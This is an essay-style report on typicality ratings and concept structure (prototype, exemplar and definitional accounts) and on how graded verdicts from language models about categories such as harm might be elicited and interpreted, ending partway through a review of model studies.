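# Inferring from graded ratings whether a language model's concept of harm is a prototype or a definition

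## Typicality ratings and the structure of concepts

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied concepts by asking people how good an example of a category something is. People rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though they know that both are birds, and many researchers took ratings like these as evidence that everyday concepts are not definitions. Researchers can now ask a language model the same kind of question about harm or consent. If the model rates some acts as better examples of harm than others, that might suggest its concept of harm is a prototype (roughly, a summary of what harms are usually like) and not a definition. Whether the ratings support this conclusion depends on which question the researcher asked and what else could have produced the same ratings.

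### One case, three questions

Suppose a man reads his flatmate's diary while she is out, puts it back and never mentions it. A researcher can ask a model whether this is a harm, how good an example of a harm it is, and how bad it is. The first question is about the case's *membership* in the category, the second about its *typicality*, and the third about its *severity*. A number from 1 to 7 would be a sensible reply to any of them, so the replies are easy to mix up once they are in a spreadsheet.

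How typical a harm is can differ a good deal from how severe it is. A slap in the face is a very typical harm, but it usually does little lasting damage. A factory whose solvent seeps into a town's groundwater and takes a few years off thousands of lives does enormous damage, but it is probably not what comes to mind at the word "harm". Both are clearly harms. These are guesses about what most people would say, but the distinction requires only that such answers make sense.

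Typicality and membership are harder to separate because they usually rise together. Hampton (2007), in *Stability in Concepts and Evaluating the Truth of Generic Statements*, describes a classic design in which one group rates how typical each item is of a category and another says only whether it belongs, yes or no. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the results and found that the chance of a "yes" mostly rose with typicality, but with systematic deviations. Some of these came from unfamiliar items, and some from associations that affected typicality ratings but were irrelevant to membership. There is also evidence that deeper features matter more for membership than for typicality. In Hampton's example, nearly all car tyres are both black and round, but a white round object is far more likely to be a tyre than a black square one.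 Similarly, physical contact might make an act a more typical harm but have little to do with whether it is a harm.

On the usual view in cognitive science, as Medin and Rips (2005) describe it in *Concepts and Categories*, a concept is something in the mind that represents a particular set of things. This report uses the word in a weaker sense for a language model, to mean whatever stable pattern explains the model's verdicts about a category, without assuming that the model has a mind. If the verdict on the diary changes with every rewording of the question, there may be no stable pattern, and so no structure to infer.

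### Definition, prototype, exemplars

The oldest account is that a concept is a definition. Smith and Medin (1981) call this the classical view and take its central claim to be that a concept's features are singly necessary and jointly sufficient, so every member has all of them and anything that has all of them is a member. A triangle, for example, is a closed figure with three sides. A candidate definition of harm might be that an event harms a person if and only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. To classify an item, one checks whether it meets every condition. It may be hard to tell whether the flatmate in the diary case is worse off for an intrusion she never discovers, but once that is settled, the intrusion either is a harm or is not, and if it is, it is as much a harm as the slap.

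A prototype is a summary of the features common among a category's members, with more weight on some features than on others. To classify an item, one adds up the weights of the features it shares with the summary and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a cutoff c. In symbols, the item belongs if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > c, where each w is a feature's weight and each x is 1 if the item has that feature and 0 if it lacks it. No feature has to be present in every member. Threshold models add that the cutoff moves from one occasion to the next. Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006), warns against picturing the prototype as the best single example. A summary can record that apples may be red, green, brown or yellow, but a single apple with all four colours would be unusual. The account also explains typicality, since an item far above the cutoff is a better example than one that barely passes.

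In exemplar models, memory stores individual cases instead of a summary of the category, and people tend to put a new item in the category whose stored cases it most resembles on average. The diary would count as a harm if it were more similar to remembered burglaries and betrayals than to remembered acts that hurt nobody. The process is explicitly probabilistic, so people will sometimes put an item in one category and sometimes in another if it resembles the cases in both about equally.

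Prototype and exemplar accounts both explain classification by similarity, and Hampton notes that they make much the same predictions about doubtful cases. Graded ratings might at best support a similarity account over a rule-based one. By themselves, they would not show whether a concept is a summary, as in prototype accounts, or a store of cases, as in exemplar accounts.

### How Rosch measured typicality

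The standard way to ask about typicality comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975), she gave students lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including fruit, bird, furniture and weapon, and analysed the forms of 209 students. They rated how well each item fitted their "idea or image" of the category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor fit. The instructions gave two examples: an orange-red is still red but not as good a red as a true red, and a retriever is a very "doggy" dog while a Pekinese is less so.

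Rosch told her raters that how good an example is has nothing to do with how much they like it. Her example was a person who would prefer to own a Pekinese but can still see that it is not what people mean by dogginess. A version of her instructions for harm would need to warn raters that the rating has nothing to do with how bad the act is. The bottom of her scale, 7, meant a very poor fit "or is not a member at all", so a rating of 7 could mean either an odd member or a non-member, which mixes typicality with membership. Rosch ran a later experiment to check that her poor examples weren't simply things that people left out of the category. A scale built this way would be much harder to interpret for harm than for birds or fruit, because people mostly know what counts as a bird or a fruit but disagree about whether many acts count as harm.

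The ratings were very consistent. When Rosch split the raters at random into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category, and raters from the east and west coasts of the United States agreed at 0.92 or higher. For nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of raters gave the top item a score of 1. But these correlations are between averages over large groups, which hide considerable variation in individual ratings. In a later study by Hampton and Lara Olufon, individuals ranked nine members of a category for typicality, then ranked them again a week later. The median correlation between a person's two rankings was 0.77, and items near the top of the list kept their rank more often than those near the bottom.

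Rosch kept only categories whose members could be shown in a picture, which excluded common categories such as "relative" and "number". An earlier study of hers included some abstract categories, but with only six items in each. Applying her findings to abstract concepts such as harm and consent is therefore an extrapolation, however reliable the findings are for categories such as fruit and furniture.

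### Family resemblance

Ratings show that people can order the members of a category by typicality, but not where that order comes from. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, took an answer from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein: the things a word applies to may have no feature in common but be linked by overlapping similarities, as the members of a family are. They predicted that the most typical members of a category would share the most attributes with the other members.

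Their main experiment used six categories with 20 items in each. Weapons, for instance, ranged from the most typical (gun, knife and sword) to the least (words, foot and screwdriver). Each of 400 students saw six items, one from each category, and had 90 seconds to list the attributes of each, so 20 students described every item. Two judges then removed attributes that were clearly false of an item. They also added attributes that were clearly true of it, but only ones that students had listed for other items in the same category.

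An attribute's weight is the number of items in the category that have it, from 1 to 20, and an item's family-resemblance score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. Four harms, each with three invented attributes, illustrate the arithmetic.

| Item | Attributes and their weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger | on purpose (3), victim notices (3), hurts the body (2) | 8 |
| Stealing a wallet | on purpose (3), victim notices (3), costs money (1) | 7 |
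| Food poisoning from a careless kitchen | victim notices (3), hurts the body (2), comes from carelessness (1) | 6 |
| Secretly reading a flatmate's diary | on purpose (3), invades privacy (1), betrays trust (1) | 5 |

"On purpose" has a weight of 3 because it applies to the punch, the theft and the diary. No attribute applies to all four items, but the punch still scores highest because it shares most of its attributes with other items. The diary has just as many attributes but shares fewer of them. The scores do not track severity, since a bad case of food poisoning can be far worse than a lost wallet yet scores lower. They also don't show whether an item is a harm, because the researcher decides that when choosing the items. The method would give the diary a score of 5 whether or not reading it was a harm.

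Rosch and Mervis worried that the plain sum treats the step from one item to two the same as the step from 18 to 19, so they also computed a version that sums the natural logarithms of the weights. An attribute found in only one item then adds nothing. In the example, the scores become about 2.9, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.1, in the same order as before. The two versions also gave nearly identical rankings in the experiment.

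Both versions predicted typicality closely. For each category, the table gives the rank correlation between the plain score and rated typicality, the number of attributes common to the five most typical items, and the number common to the five least typical.

| Category | Correlation with typicality | Shared by the five most typical | Shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
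| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Only four of the six categories had an attribute that applied to all 20 items, and each of those had just one. Some of these attributes could not define their category. "You eat it", for example, is true of every fruit but also of bread. Rosch and Mervis used the last two columns to explain why people still feel sure that a common element exists. A person who hears "vehicle" thinks of cars and trucks, which share many features, and assumes that vehicles in general have them. Someone who tries to define harm while thinking of punches and thefts could easily make the same mistake. But the students had only ninety seconds to write down whatever occurred to them. People might not list a condition as abstract as "leaves someone worse off" even if it held for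 every harm, so failing to find common attributes this way is weak evidence that none exist.

The same result appeared with pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, with correlations from 0.69 for lamps to 0.94 for cars. Unlike furniture and vehicles, these categories have members that share many attributes. Typicality varied with the attributes that some chairs, for example, have and others lack, so a category can evidently have graded typicality even when its members have many attributes in common.

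These findings are correlational, so Rosch and Mervis also built artificial categories. One consisted of six letter strings, of which the first three were JXPHM, XPHMQ and PHMQB. Each string drops the first letter of the one before it and adds a new letter at the end. No letter occurs in all six strings, and the middle two overlap most with the rest. Students learned to tell such a set from another that shared no letters with it. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the outer ones, and after practice they recognised the middle strings faster (560 milliseconds against 692). They also ranked the middle strings as much more typical. In a control set whose strings all overlapped equally, none of these differences was significant.

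In a further experiment, people learned sets of the control kind alongside a contrasting category that shared some of their letters. The strings with few shared letters became the typical ones. How typical something seems thus depends partly on what people are distinguishing it from. If that carries over to harm, an act might get one rating when contrasted with "a mere annoyance" and another when contrasted with "a kindness", and a researcher who never mentions an alternative leaves the comparison unspecified.

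The letter strings provide the best causal evidence in the work. They show that unequal overlap among members is enough to produce a typicality gradient, even when no feature is common to all of them, but not that such overlap produces every gradient.

### What else goes with typicality

Typicality ratings correlate with behaviour on many other tasks. People confirm that a finch is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is one. Medin and Rips describe this difference in terms of how much a person's knowledge of the item overlaps with their knowledge of the category. When people list the members of a category, they tend to name the typical ones earlier. They also draw stronger inferences from typical members, so they extend a new fact about robins to other birds more readily than a new fact about penguins.

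People may classify typical birds faster and list them earlier only because words like "robin" occur more often with "bird". Hampton tested this explanation by comparing typical birds (such as nightingale, swift and dove) with atypical ones (such as ostrich, penguin and emu) that people name equally often and find equally familiar. He also compared birds that were equally typical but named at different frequencies. Adding confusable wrong answers (is a bat a bird?) increased the effect of typicality on speed but did not change the effect of naming frequency. An earlier task that brought the items to mind reduced the effect of naming frequency, at least when the wrong answers were easy to reject, but did not change the effect of typicality. So in people, similarity seems to have an effect beyond word association. Showing the same for a language model would take a comparable experiment, because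 its training makes word association a more serious rival explanation.

Hampton cites work by Lawrence Barsalou, who found that typicality ratings for ordinary categories reflected not only resemblance to other members but also how often people meet the item and how well it fits an ideal. Later work by Douglas Medin and Scott Atran found that the ideal often matters more than resemblance outside student populations. This is a problem for harm because a rater who takes the "best" example of a harm to be the most harmful one will be rating severity as well as typicality, and the warning in the instructions may not prevent this.

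### From ratings to structure

The argument from a model's ratings to the structure of its concept can be set out in four lines.

1. A model gives graded ratings to cases of harm, and gives much the same ratings when the researcher repeats the question.
2. If the model's concept of harm were a prototype, its ratings would be graded.
3. If the concept were a definition, its ratings would not be graded.
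4. So the concept is a prototype and not a definition.

The term "graded ratings" is ambiguous. The ratings could be answers about membership, typicality or severity, and the grade could be a number on a scale, the probability the model gives to the word "yes", or the share of "yes" answers over many repetitions. Even if the ratings ruled out a definition, they would not show that the concept is a prototype, because exemplar models also predict graded ratings.

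The inference from graded ratings to a prototype depends mostly on the claim that a definition would produce no gradient, which the founding studies do not establish. Rosch and Mervis presented family resemblance as an alternative to defining features, but they also believed the principle applied to categories whether or not these had formal criteria for membership. They found gradients even for chairs and cars, whose members had many attributes in common. People also give graded ratings to odd numbers, which have an exact definition. Rosch and Mervis called family resemblance a descriptive principle, meaning that it describes how attributes are spread over a category's members and leaves open how people classify them. By Hampton's account, Rosch warned a few years later against confusing prototype effects with the theory that prototypes represent concepts in the mind, and she doubted that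 the theory was true.

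## Why a typicality gradient does not by itself show a prototype

A gradient for harm would be good evidence that harm has no definition if people gave graded ratings only to concepts without definitions. We can check this by collecting ratings for categories that clearly have definitions. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) used four: odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure (a flat shape such as a square). They compared these with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, which earlier researchers had studied as prototype categories.

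### Good and bad examples of an even number

In their first experiment, Armstrong and colleagues repeated a rating task that Rosch had published in 1973. In her results for fruit, which Laurence and Margolis (1999) reproduce in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, the average ratings ran from 1.3 for apple to 4.7 for fig and 6.2 for olive, where 1 is the best score. Armstrong and colleagues found graded ratings in all eight of their categories. For instance, people rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34, although both divide evenly by two.

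The second experiment measured how long people took to confirm that an item belonged to its category. They were faster with typical items in both kinds of category. They took less time to confirm that 8 is an even number than that 34 is, just as they took less time to confirm that an orange is a fruit than that a fig is. Some of the difference between the numbers may have arisen because 8 is smaller and shorter to read, but that would also be a reason not to treat fast responses as the mark of a prototype.

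To test whether raters really believed that 8 is more even than 34, Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership in each category is a matter of degree, then gave the same people the rating task. According to Laurence and Margolis, every participant said that a number is either even or not, and many said the same about fruit. The participants still gave graded ratings to all the categories. Since they had answered the direct question first, it is hard to argue that they had not thought about whether evenness comes in degrees. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a method which gets the same kind of response to fruit and to plane geometry figures is "not revealing about the structure of concepts".

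The answers about fruit also show a limit of the direct question. Many people think that fruit has a strict boundary, but few could say where it lies. They may assume that a botanist knows. Similarly, a language model could say that an act either is a harm or is not without having a definition that draws the boundary.

### Asking about membership separately

Armstrong and colleagues asked people about degrees of membership for a category as a whole. Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, asked about individual items. In his study, 19 students rated how typical each item was of a category and then to what degree it was a member. Kalish worried that an ordinary scale would push people towards graded answers, so he made both ends of the scale absolute. A student could say that a bat is "not at all" a bird (0), "completely" a bird (8), or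 something in between (1 to 7).

All the items were atypical. The defined category was "female", and its items included "waitress" and "househusband". About 80 per cent of the membership answers for this category were absolute, compared with 46 per cent of the typicality answers, so the students distinguished between the two questions at least somewhat. But about a fifth of their membership answers were graded, even though Kalish had picked the category because membership in it was supposed to be all-or-none.

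That fifth matters when researchers ask a language model the same question. If a model rates reading a flatmate's diary as a harm "to degree 5", they can infer little from the answer until they know how often the model gives such answers about even numbers. Kalish made a similar comparison for animals and artefacts and found significantly more graded membership answers for both than for "female". About 40 per cent of the answers for penguin were graded, compared with less than 10 per cent for hummingbird. He was cautious about the result because the typicality ratings showed a similar pattern and might have influenced the membership ratings.

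In a second study he did not use ratings. Twenty other students read about pairs of people who disagreed over what to call something. For example, John says that a strange animal is a bird, and Jane says that it is not. The students had to decide whether some fact would prove one of them wrong or whether people could legitimately disagree. Very few allowed disagreement about defined categories such as "square" and "odd number", while most allowed it about graded ones such as "tall" and "friendly". Animals fell in between, with 42 per cent of students allowing it for lizards and 20 per cent for dogs.

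One could ask a model the same thing about two people who disagree over whether the diary was a harm, but the answer would be hard to interpret. In pilot work, many of the students who allowed disagreement about animals reasoned that the two people might be using different criteria. Someone who thinks harm means a setback to a person's welfare could likewise disagree about the diary with someone who thinks it means a violation of a person's rights, even if each had a sharp definition.

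### From even numbers to harm

The argument from these experiments to harm is short.

1. People know a definition of "even number", and they agree that every whole number either meets it or does not.
2. They still rate some even numbers as better examples than others.
3. So people can give graded ratings to a category whose definition they know.
4. So graded ratings of harms do not show that the concept of harm lacks a definition.

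This removes the premise that a definition would produce no gradient, on which the inference from ratings to structure mostly depended. It does not show that harm has a definition. Nor does it quite show that a gradient is no evidence at all, since gradients could still be more common among prototypes than among definitions. How much a gradient should move someone depends on the ratio of two probabilities:

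odds of prototype over definition, given a gradient = (chance of a gradient if prototype ÷ chance of a gradient if definition) × odds beforehand

Suppose, using invented figures, that 99 per cent of prototype concepts and 95 per cent of definitional ones produce a gradient. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.04, so observing a gradient should raise someone's confidence in a prototype from 50 per cent to only about 51. All four of the defined categories that Armstrong and colleagues tested produced gradients, which suggests that the real figure for definitional concepts is high, although four categories is a small sample. The figure could also be different for language models than for people. If a model gave every even number the same rating but gave harms a wide range of ratings, which is easy to check, the gradient for harm would be stronger evidence of a prototype than it is in a person.

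Laurence and Margolis think Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion goes too far. They suggest that typicality ratings may well reveal a prototype, including for "even number", as long as we don't assume that a prototype makes membership a matter of degree. On this view, people have a summary of what even numbers are usually like, and they consult it when asked for a good example. They also know the definition, and use it to decide whether a number is even.

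If that is right, the conclusion that harm is "a prototype and not a definition" combines two claims. A gradient might support the claim that a model has something like a prototype of harm, but it would not support the claim that the model has no definition of harm, because a concept could have both.

### A definition with a prototype attached

Armstrong and colleagues discuss the dual account, on which a concept could have both a definition and a prototype, as a way of making sense of their results. On this account, a concept has a *core*, which fixes what belongs to it, and an *identification procedure*, which people use to recognise members quickly. The core of "grandmother" is being the mother of someone's parent. The identification procedure uses features like grey hair, which are easier to see than family relationships. Typicality ratings and response times would come from the identification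 procedure, and considered judgements about membership would come from the core.

Typicality gradients are hard to explain with a definition alone. According to Laurence and Margolis, Smith and Medin described one way to try. If atypical members have more features than typical ones, and people check every feature in turn, then atypical members should take longer to classify and produce more errors. But there is no reason to think that an atypical bird has more features than a typical one, and people usually list fewer for it. On this account, people should also take longer to judge that a chicken is not a fish than that a robin is not a fish, and they don't. So a defender of definitions needs something besides the definition, and the identification procedure supplies it.

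Smith and Medin note that defenders of the classical view have mostly been interested in the core of concepts, and much less in how people identify members. Such a defender could accept every typicality finding and keep the classical view, by saying that ratings and response times all come from the identification procedure. A critic can then reasonably ask what the core is for, and what would count as evidence that there isn't one. The answer has to be that the core shows up in what people say about membership when they have time to think. *Gradable nouns as concepts without prototypes* (De Vries, 2018) gives a suitable example, the number 12, which looks a lot like 11 and 21 but is clearly not odd.

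De Vries also describes a classification by the linguists Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee that separates whether a concept has a prototype from whether resemblance to the prototype decides membership. The classification allows several combinations of the two.

| Examples | Has a prototype | Prototype decides membership | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| odd number, inanimate | no | no | sharp |
| grandmother, bird | yes | no | sharp |
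| adolescent | yes | no | vague |
| red, chair | yes | yes | vague |
| tall | no | no | vague |

A concept can have a definition without having an exact boundary. An adolescent is someone too old to be a child and too young to be an adult, but "child" and "adult" have no exact boundaries, so "adolescent" has none either. Harm could be similar. "Leaves someone worse off" might be the correct definition even if it is unclear whether the flatmate with the diary is worse off. People could also have a vivid prototype of harm, such as a punch or a theft, that plays no part in settling such cases. The classification is tentative, and other people might fill in the rows differently. But people gave graded ratings to odd numbers, which are in the row for concepts with a sharp boundary and no prototype, so we could not tell from a gradient for harm which row it belongs in.

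Suppose a language model defines harm as "leaves someone worse off" and then rates cases by how much they resemble a punch. On the dual account, a definitional concept could produce these ratings, since people do the same with even numbers. The model might use the definition to judge what counts as a harm and resemblance to judge what is a good example. The ratings therefore don't show that the model has only learned to recite the definition.

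The model may also not use the definition at all when it judges a case. It has read many definitions of harm and can produce one on request either way. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need a case where the definition and the resemblance lead to different answers, such as a surgeon removing an inflamed appendix. Like a punch, the operation is deliberate and injures the body, but it leaves the patient better off. If the model rated the operation a fairly good example of harm but firmly classified it as not a harm, the dual account would fit well. If it classified the operation as a harm, it would probably not be using the definition it recited to judge cases.

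It is also unclear what "quick" would mean for a model. People use an identification procedure partly because checking the definition takes time or information they lack. The nearest equivalent might be a model that has to answer in a single word instead of writing out its reasoning first. If resemblance affected the one-word answers but not the reasoned ones, that would look something like a quick procedure with a core definition behind it. This is only an analogy, and the difference could have other causes.

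### Ideals, frequency and salience

A typicality gradient might not come from a prototype at all. In a 1985 study, Barsalou used regression to show that resemblance to other category members, closeness to an ideal, and frequency each predicted typicality ratings after controlling for the other two. He also tested categories built around a goal, such as things to eat on a diet. For these, ideals and frequency still predicted the ratings, but resemblance did not. For example, the best example of a diet food is the one with the fewest calories, even if most diet foods have more.

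Laurence and Margolis report that typicality ratings mostly do not correlate with how frequent or familiar an item is. This need not conflict with Barsalou's result, because he measured how often people meet an item *as a member of the category*, which can differ from how familiar the item is overall. For example, most people have seen many screwdrivers, but few have seen one used as a weapon, and a measure of general familiarity would miss that difference.

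The same problem would arise with a language model. To rule out frequency, a researcher might count how often words like "assault" occur in ordinary text and find that the counts don't predict the ratings. But the ratings could still depend on how often writers describe assaults as harms, which is harder to count but closer to what Barsalou had in mind.

De Vries found that apparent prototype effects for nouns such as "genius" and "nerd" went with how familiar people were with the example and how they felt about it. She argues that we can predict whether something counts as a bird from its resemblance to a robin, but we can't predict whether someone counts as a genius from her resemblance to Albert Einstein. Einstein may seem to be the perfect example of a genius because he comes to mind first, even if people have no prototype of genius.

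Part of her argument is that genius has no upper limit, because we can always imagine someone cleverer. On Kamp and Partee's account, a prototype embodies a concept to the greatest possible degree, so a concept with no greatest degree has no prototype. Harm seems to be such a concept, since we can usually imagine a worse harm. I wouldn't put much weight on this part of her argument, because a prototype in the sense of a summary of common features doesn't need an upper limit. But the part about familiarity and feeling does apply to harm. Assault and murder are familiar from the news and provoke strong feelings, which might be enough to put them at the top of a list of "good examples of harm" without any averaging over harms in general.

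These explanations predict different ratings from a language model. If an ideal drives the ratings, they should rise with severity, so murder should rate higher than a punch. If frequency or salience drives them, they should be highest for the harms that people write about most, even when these are unusual among harms as a whole. If a prototype in the strict sense drives them, they should be highest for the acts that share the most features with other harms. These predictions overlap a good deal because the harms that people write about are often severe, so it would take carefully chosen cases to distinguish the explanations.

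### When people get odd numbers wrong

The argument from defined categories assumes that people who know the rule for even numbers use it. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan challenged this assumption in *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013). He reports that some educated adults classified 798 as odd, and that a sizeable minority believed 400 is more even than 798. The first two digits of 798 are odd, which makes it look less like an even number but has no bearing on whether it is one. He also reports that people often refused to count scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, as triangles.

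Almost all adults understand that only the last digit determines whether a number is even or odd, and Barncard (2013) says in *Even or odd*, a report from Lupyan's university, that the study's participants did too. Lupyan found the mistakes among people who could state the full conditions for membership, and across different levels of education. He concluded that people only approximate a rule when they apply it, and never fully ignore the details of the particular case.

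The errors on 798 are awkward for the dual account, and Lupyan saw the same pattern in tasks with no time limit. That makes it harder to argue that people relied on the quick identification procedure and would have consulted the core if they had taken longer. If people can state the definition, have all the time they need and still give the wrong answer, then those answers, at least, do not come from the core.

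One could still say that the core usually determines people's judgements, since only some people called 798 odd and the rest presumably applied the rule correctly. People make mistakes in long division too, and we don't conclude that they have no rule for it. I think this is a reasonable reply to the strongest reading of Lupyan's results, on which nobody really follows rules. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that resemblance can influence judgements of membership, because a person who was merely careless would have no particular reason to go wrong on triangles that look unusual.

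Lupyan's results also complicate the argument from even numbers to harm, which relied on people having a definitional concept of "even number". If their concept only approximates the definition, then "even number" is not a clean example of a definitional concept that produces a gradient. Even so, a gradient would not show that a concept is a prototype without a definition. People know that even numbers have an exact boundary and mostly respect it, but they still give graded ratings, and a researcher who had only those ratings could not tell that the boundary was there.

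The mistakes can reveal what the ratings could not. Saying that 798 is odd contradicts the definition of an even number, whereas saying that 34 is a poor example of one does not, because the definition doesn't rank examples. The mistake about 798 also fits its odd digits, 7 and 9, which gives us some idea of what the person was relying on instead of the definition.

Harm is harder to test than a concept from arithmetic, because there is no agreed answer to check the model against. If a model classifies removing an appendix as a harm, we cannot simply mark it wrong, but we can compare that verdict with its other answers. Suppose it defines harm as leaving someone worse off, answers that the patient is better off for the operation, and still classifies the operation as a harm. These answers are inconsistent, but a single case cannot show whether the model is classifying by resemblance or using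 a different definition from the one it gave, such as "any damage to the body".

A series of cases might show whether the model is using a definition or a prototype. If it is using "any damage to the body", its verdicts should stay the same when the surgeon becomes a stranger with a knife or the patient cries out, as long as the damage is the same. If it is judging by resemblance, these changes could reverse a verdict even though the damage is the same. The tests that separate a rule from a prototype are based on such reversals, so they need cases where the two structures disagree. A model with either kind of concept would correctly call a punch a harm and a birthday present harmless.

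## Graded verdicts from language models on everyday categories

Before running such tests on harm, a researcher must choose among several ways to get a graded verdict from a language model. These methods can give different results for the same model. Most of the evidence about them comes from categories such as birds, fruit and furniture, because psychologists have published human ratings for these categories that researchers can compare with a model's.

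### Ways to get a gradient

The most direct way to get a graded verdict from a chat model is to ask for a number. A researcher might ask it to rate, from 1 to 7, how good an example of a harm it is to read a flatmate's diary. The researcher can ask about typicality, membership and severity separately, as with a person. But the model may use the scale inconsistently, and its rating may have little to do with what leads it to call something a harm in other conversations.

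Researchers can also use the probabilities a model computes. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. A researcher can ask whether reading the diary is a harm, yes or no, and record the probability of "yes". A probability of 0.8 means that the model would usually answer "yes", not that it treats reading the diary as 80 per cent of a harm. It might fall short of 1 because the model is unsure what the question means, or be high because the model tends to say "yes" to most things. Some models only continue text and do not answer questions, so researchers measure the probability of a sentence such as "A robin is a bird". That is a weaker kind of verdict, because people hardly ever write some true sentences.

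A researcher can also ask the same yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. If the model replies in one word, the share of "yes" will normally settle near the probability of "yes", so counting is mostly useful when a company does not reveal the probabilities. But the share also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. For a yes-or-no answer, a temperature of T has this effect:

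odds of "yes" in the samples = (odds of "yes" in the model)^(1/T)

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, and at a temperature of 1 about 80 per cent of its answers will be "yes". At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, and close to zero almost every answer will be "yes". A gradient in the share of "yes" answers can therefore disappear because of a setting that has nothing to do with harm. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that temperature affected both how varied a model's word associations were and how typical they were of people's. The share of "yes" answers can also differ from the probability if the model writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning may vary between samples.

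Finally, a researcher can compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent words. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which shows roughly how similarly the model represents two words. It is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Some invented figures show how these measures could give different results for a single model. A stated rating of 7 means "a very good example of a harm".

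| Act | Stated typicality | Probability of "yes" (is it a harm?) | "Yes" in 100 samples at temperature 0.5 | Cosine similarity to "harm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punching a stranger | 7 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.45 |
| Reading a flatmate's diary | 4 | 0.80 | 94 | 0.25 |
| Bandaging a wound | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 |

The stated ratings show a clear gradient, but the sampled answers are almost all-or-none, so a researcher who saw only the samples might conclude that the model has a definition of harm. The two results are compatible because the ratings are about typicality and the samples are about membership. The probabilities are also about membership, and they differ from the samples only because of the sampling temperature.

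Stated numbers, probabilities and shares of "yes" are all verdicts, at least loosely, because the model produces or favours an answer that could be wrong. An embedding similarity is not a verdict, because it does not answer a question. It is the same number whether the researcher is studying typicality, membership or which words go together. Bandaging a wound has the highest cosine similarity to "harm" because people write about injuries and their treatment in the same places, but this does not mean that the model considers bandaging a harm. Similarity is also symmetrical, so "bird" is exactly as similar to "robin" as "robin" is to "bird", even though a robin is a kind of bird and not the reverse.

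Real models also give different results under different methods. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested whether models make inferences about how typical an event is. GPT-5.4 showed one of three effects when it answered directly, but all three when it reasoned first. The study is about events rather than categories.

### Early studies with sentence probabilities

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, tested models such as BERT and GPT-2 on 565 items from Rosch's 1975 norms, in ten categories. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "A robin is a", and measured the probability of "bird". They scored the category word rather than the item partly so that robins would not score higher than ostriches just because "robin" is a more common word.

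The rank correlations between these probabilities and Rosch's ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. All the models gave typical items higher scores on average, but they separated typical from atypical items less sharply than people did. Misra and colleagues also built a much cruder model that predicts each word from the previous four, using counts from Wikipedia. It had the lowest correlation, but came close to several of the neural networks. Much of the gradient could therefore have come from short sequences of words that the models had memorised.

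Misra and colleagues' other test was harder to pass by memorising. People generalise more readily from typical members of a category, so they measured the probability of "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax", where "dax" is a made-up word. A model might score well just by repeating "can dax", so they also tried the wrong category ("All fruits can dax") and shuffled the words of the first sentence, then controlled statistically for both. The remaining correlations with typicality were between 0.27 and 0.45. The crude model could not do this task because the name of the item was too far back for it to use.

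Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, worried that a result from a single model, like one from a single human participant, might be a fluke. They made 50 variants of each model by switching off a random tenth of its units, and repeated the sentence test on all of them. The typicality effect survived in nearly every category, but the overall correlations were weaker than for the original models. This method checks whether an effect depends on a few units, but the variants are not much like 50 different people, since they all come from the same training.

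Renner, Denis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Category Structure with Contextual Language Models and Lexical Semantic Networks*, applied different methods to a single model, BERT, and compared the results with Rosch's ratings and with British ratings that Morrow and Duffy published in 2005. When they used the probability of a category given a member, such as "bird" given "robin", the correlation was 0.40 with Rosch's ratings and 0.34 with those of Morrow and Duffy's younger adults. When they used the probability of the member given the category, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.40. The choice of which word to leave blank therefore changed the result, and the better choice depended on which set of human ratings they used.

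Renner and colleagues got some of their best results by separating the senses of ambiguous words. "Orange", for example, can be a fruit, a colour or a company, and someone rating fruit would ignore the other senses. Averaging BERT's embeddings over all uses of a word gave a correlation of 0.43 with the younger adults' ratings, and grouping the uses into senses first raised it to 0.47. A measure from WordNet, a hand-built network of word meanings, did about as well, and combining the two gave 0.55. Rosch's ratings had a correlation of only 0.66 with those of Morrow and Duffy's younger adults on the items they shared, so we shouldn't expect any model to come close to 1.

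*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) later applied sentence probabilities to narrower categories, using 187 everyday ones in Italian. For each category, it compared the example that came most readily to people with the one that came least readily, checking which made the sentence "X is a type of Y" more probable under the model. Models were worse at picking out the typical example in categories for which people had named many examples. This could be because the top example stands out less in these categories, in which case people might find them harder too.

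### Good boundaries, weak typicality

In the largest of these comparisons, *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) found that models capture categories well but typicality poorly. They combined three sets of human ratings from the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and tested more than 40 models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. Because they needed access to the models' embeddings, they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

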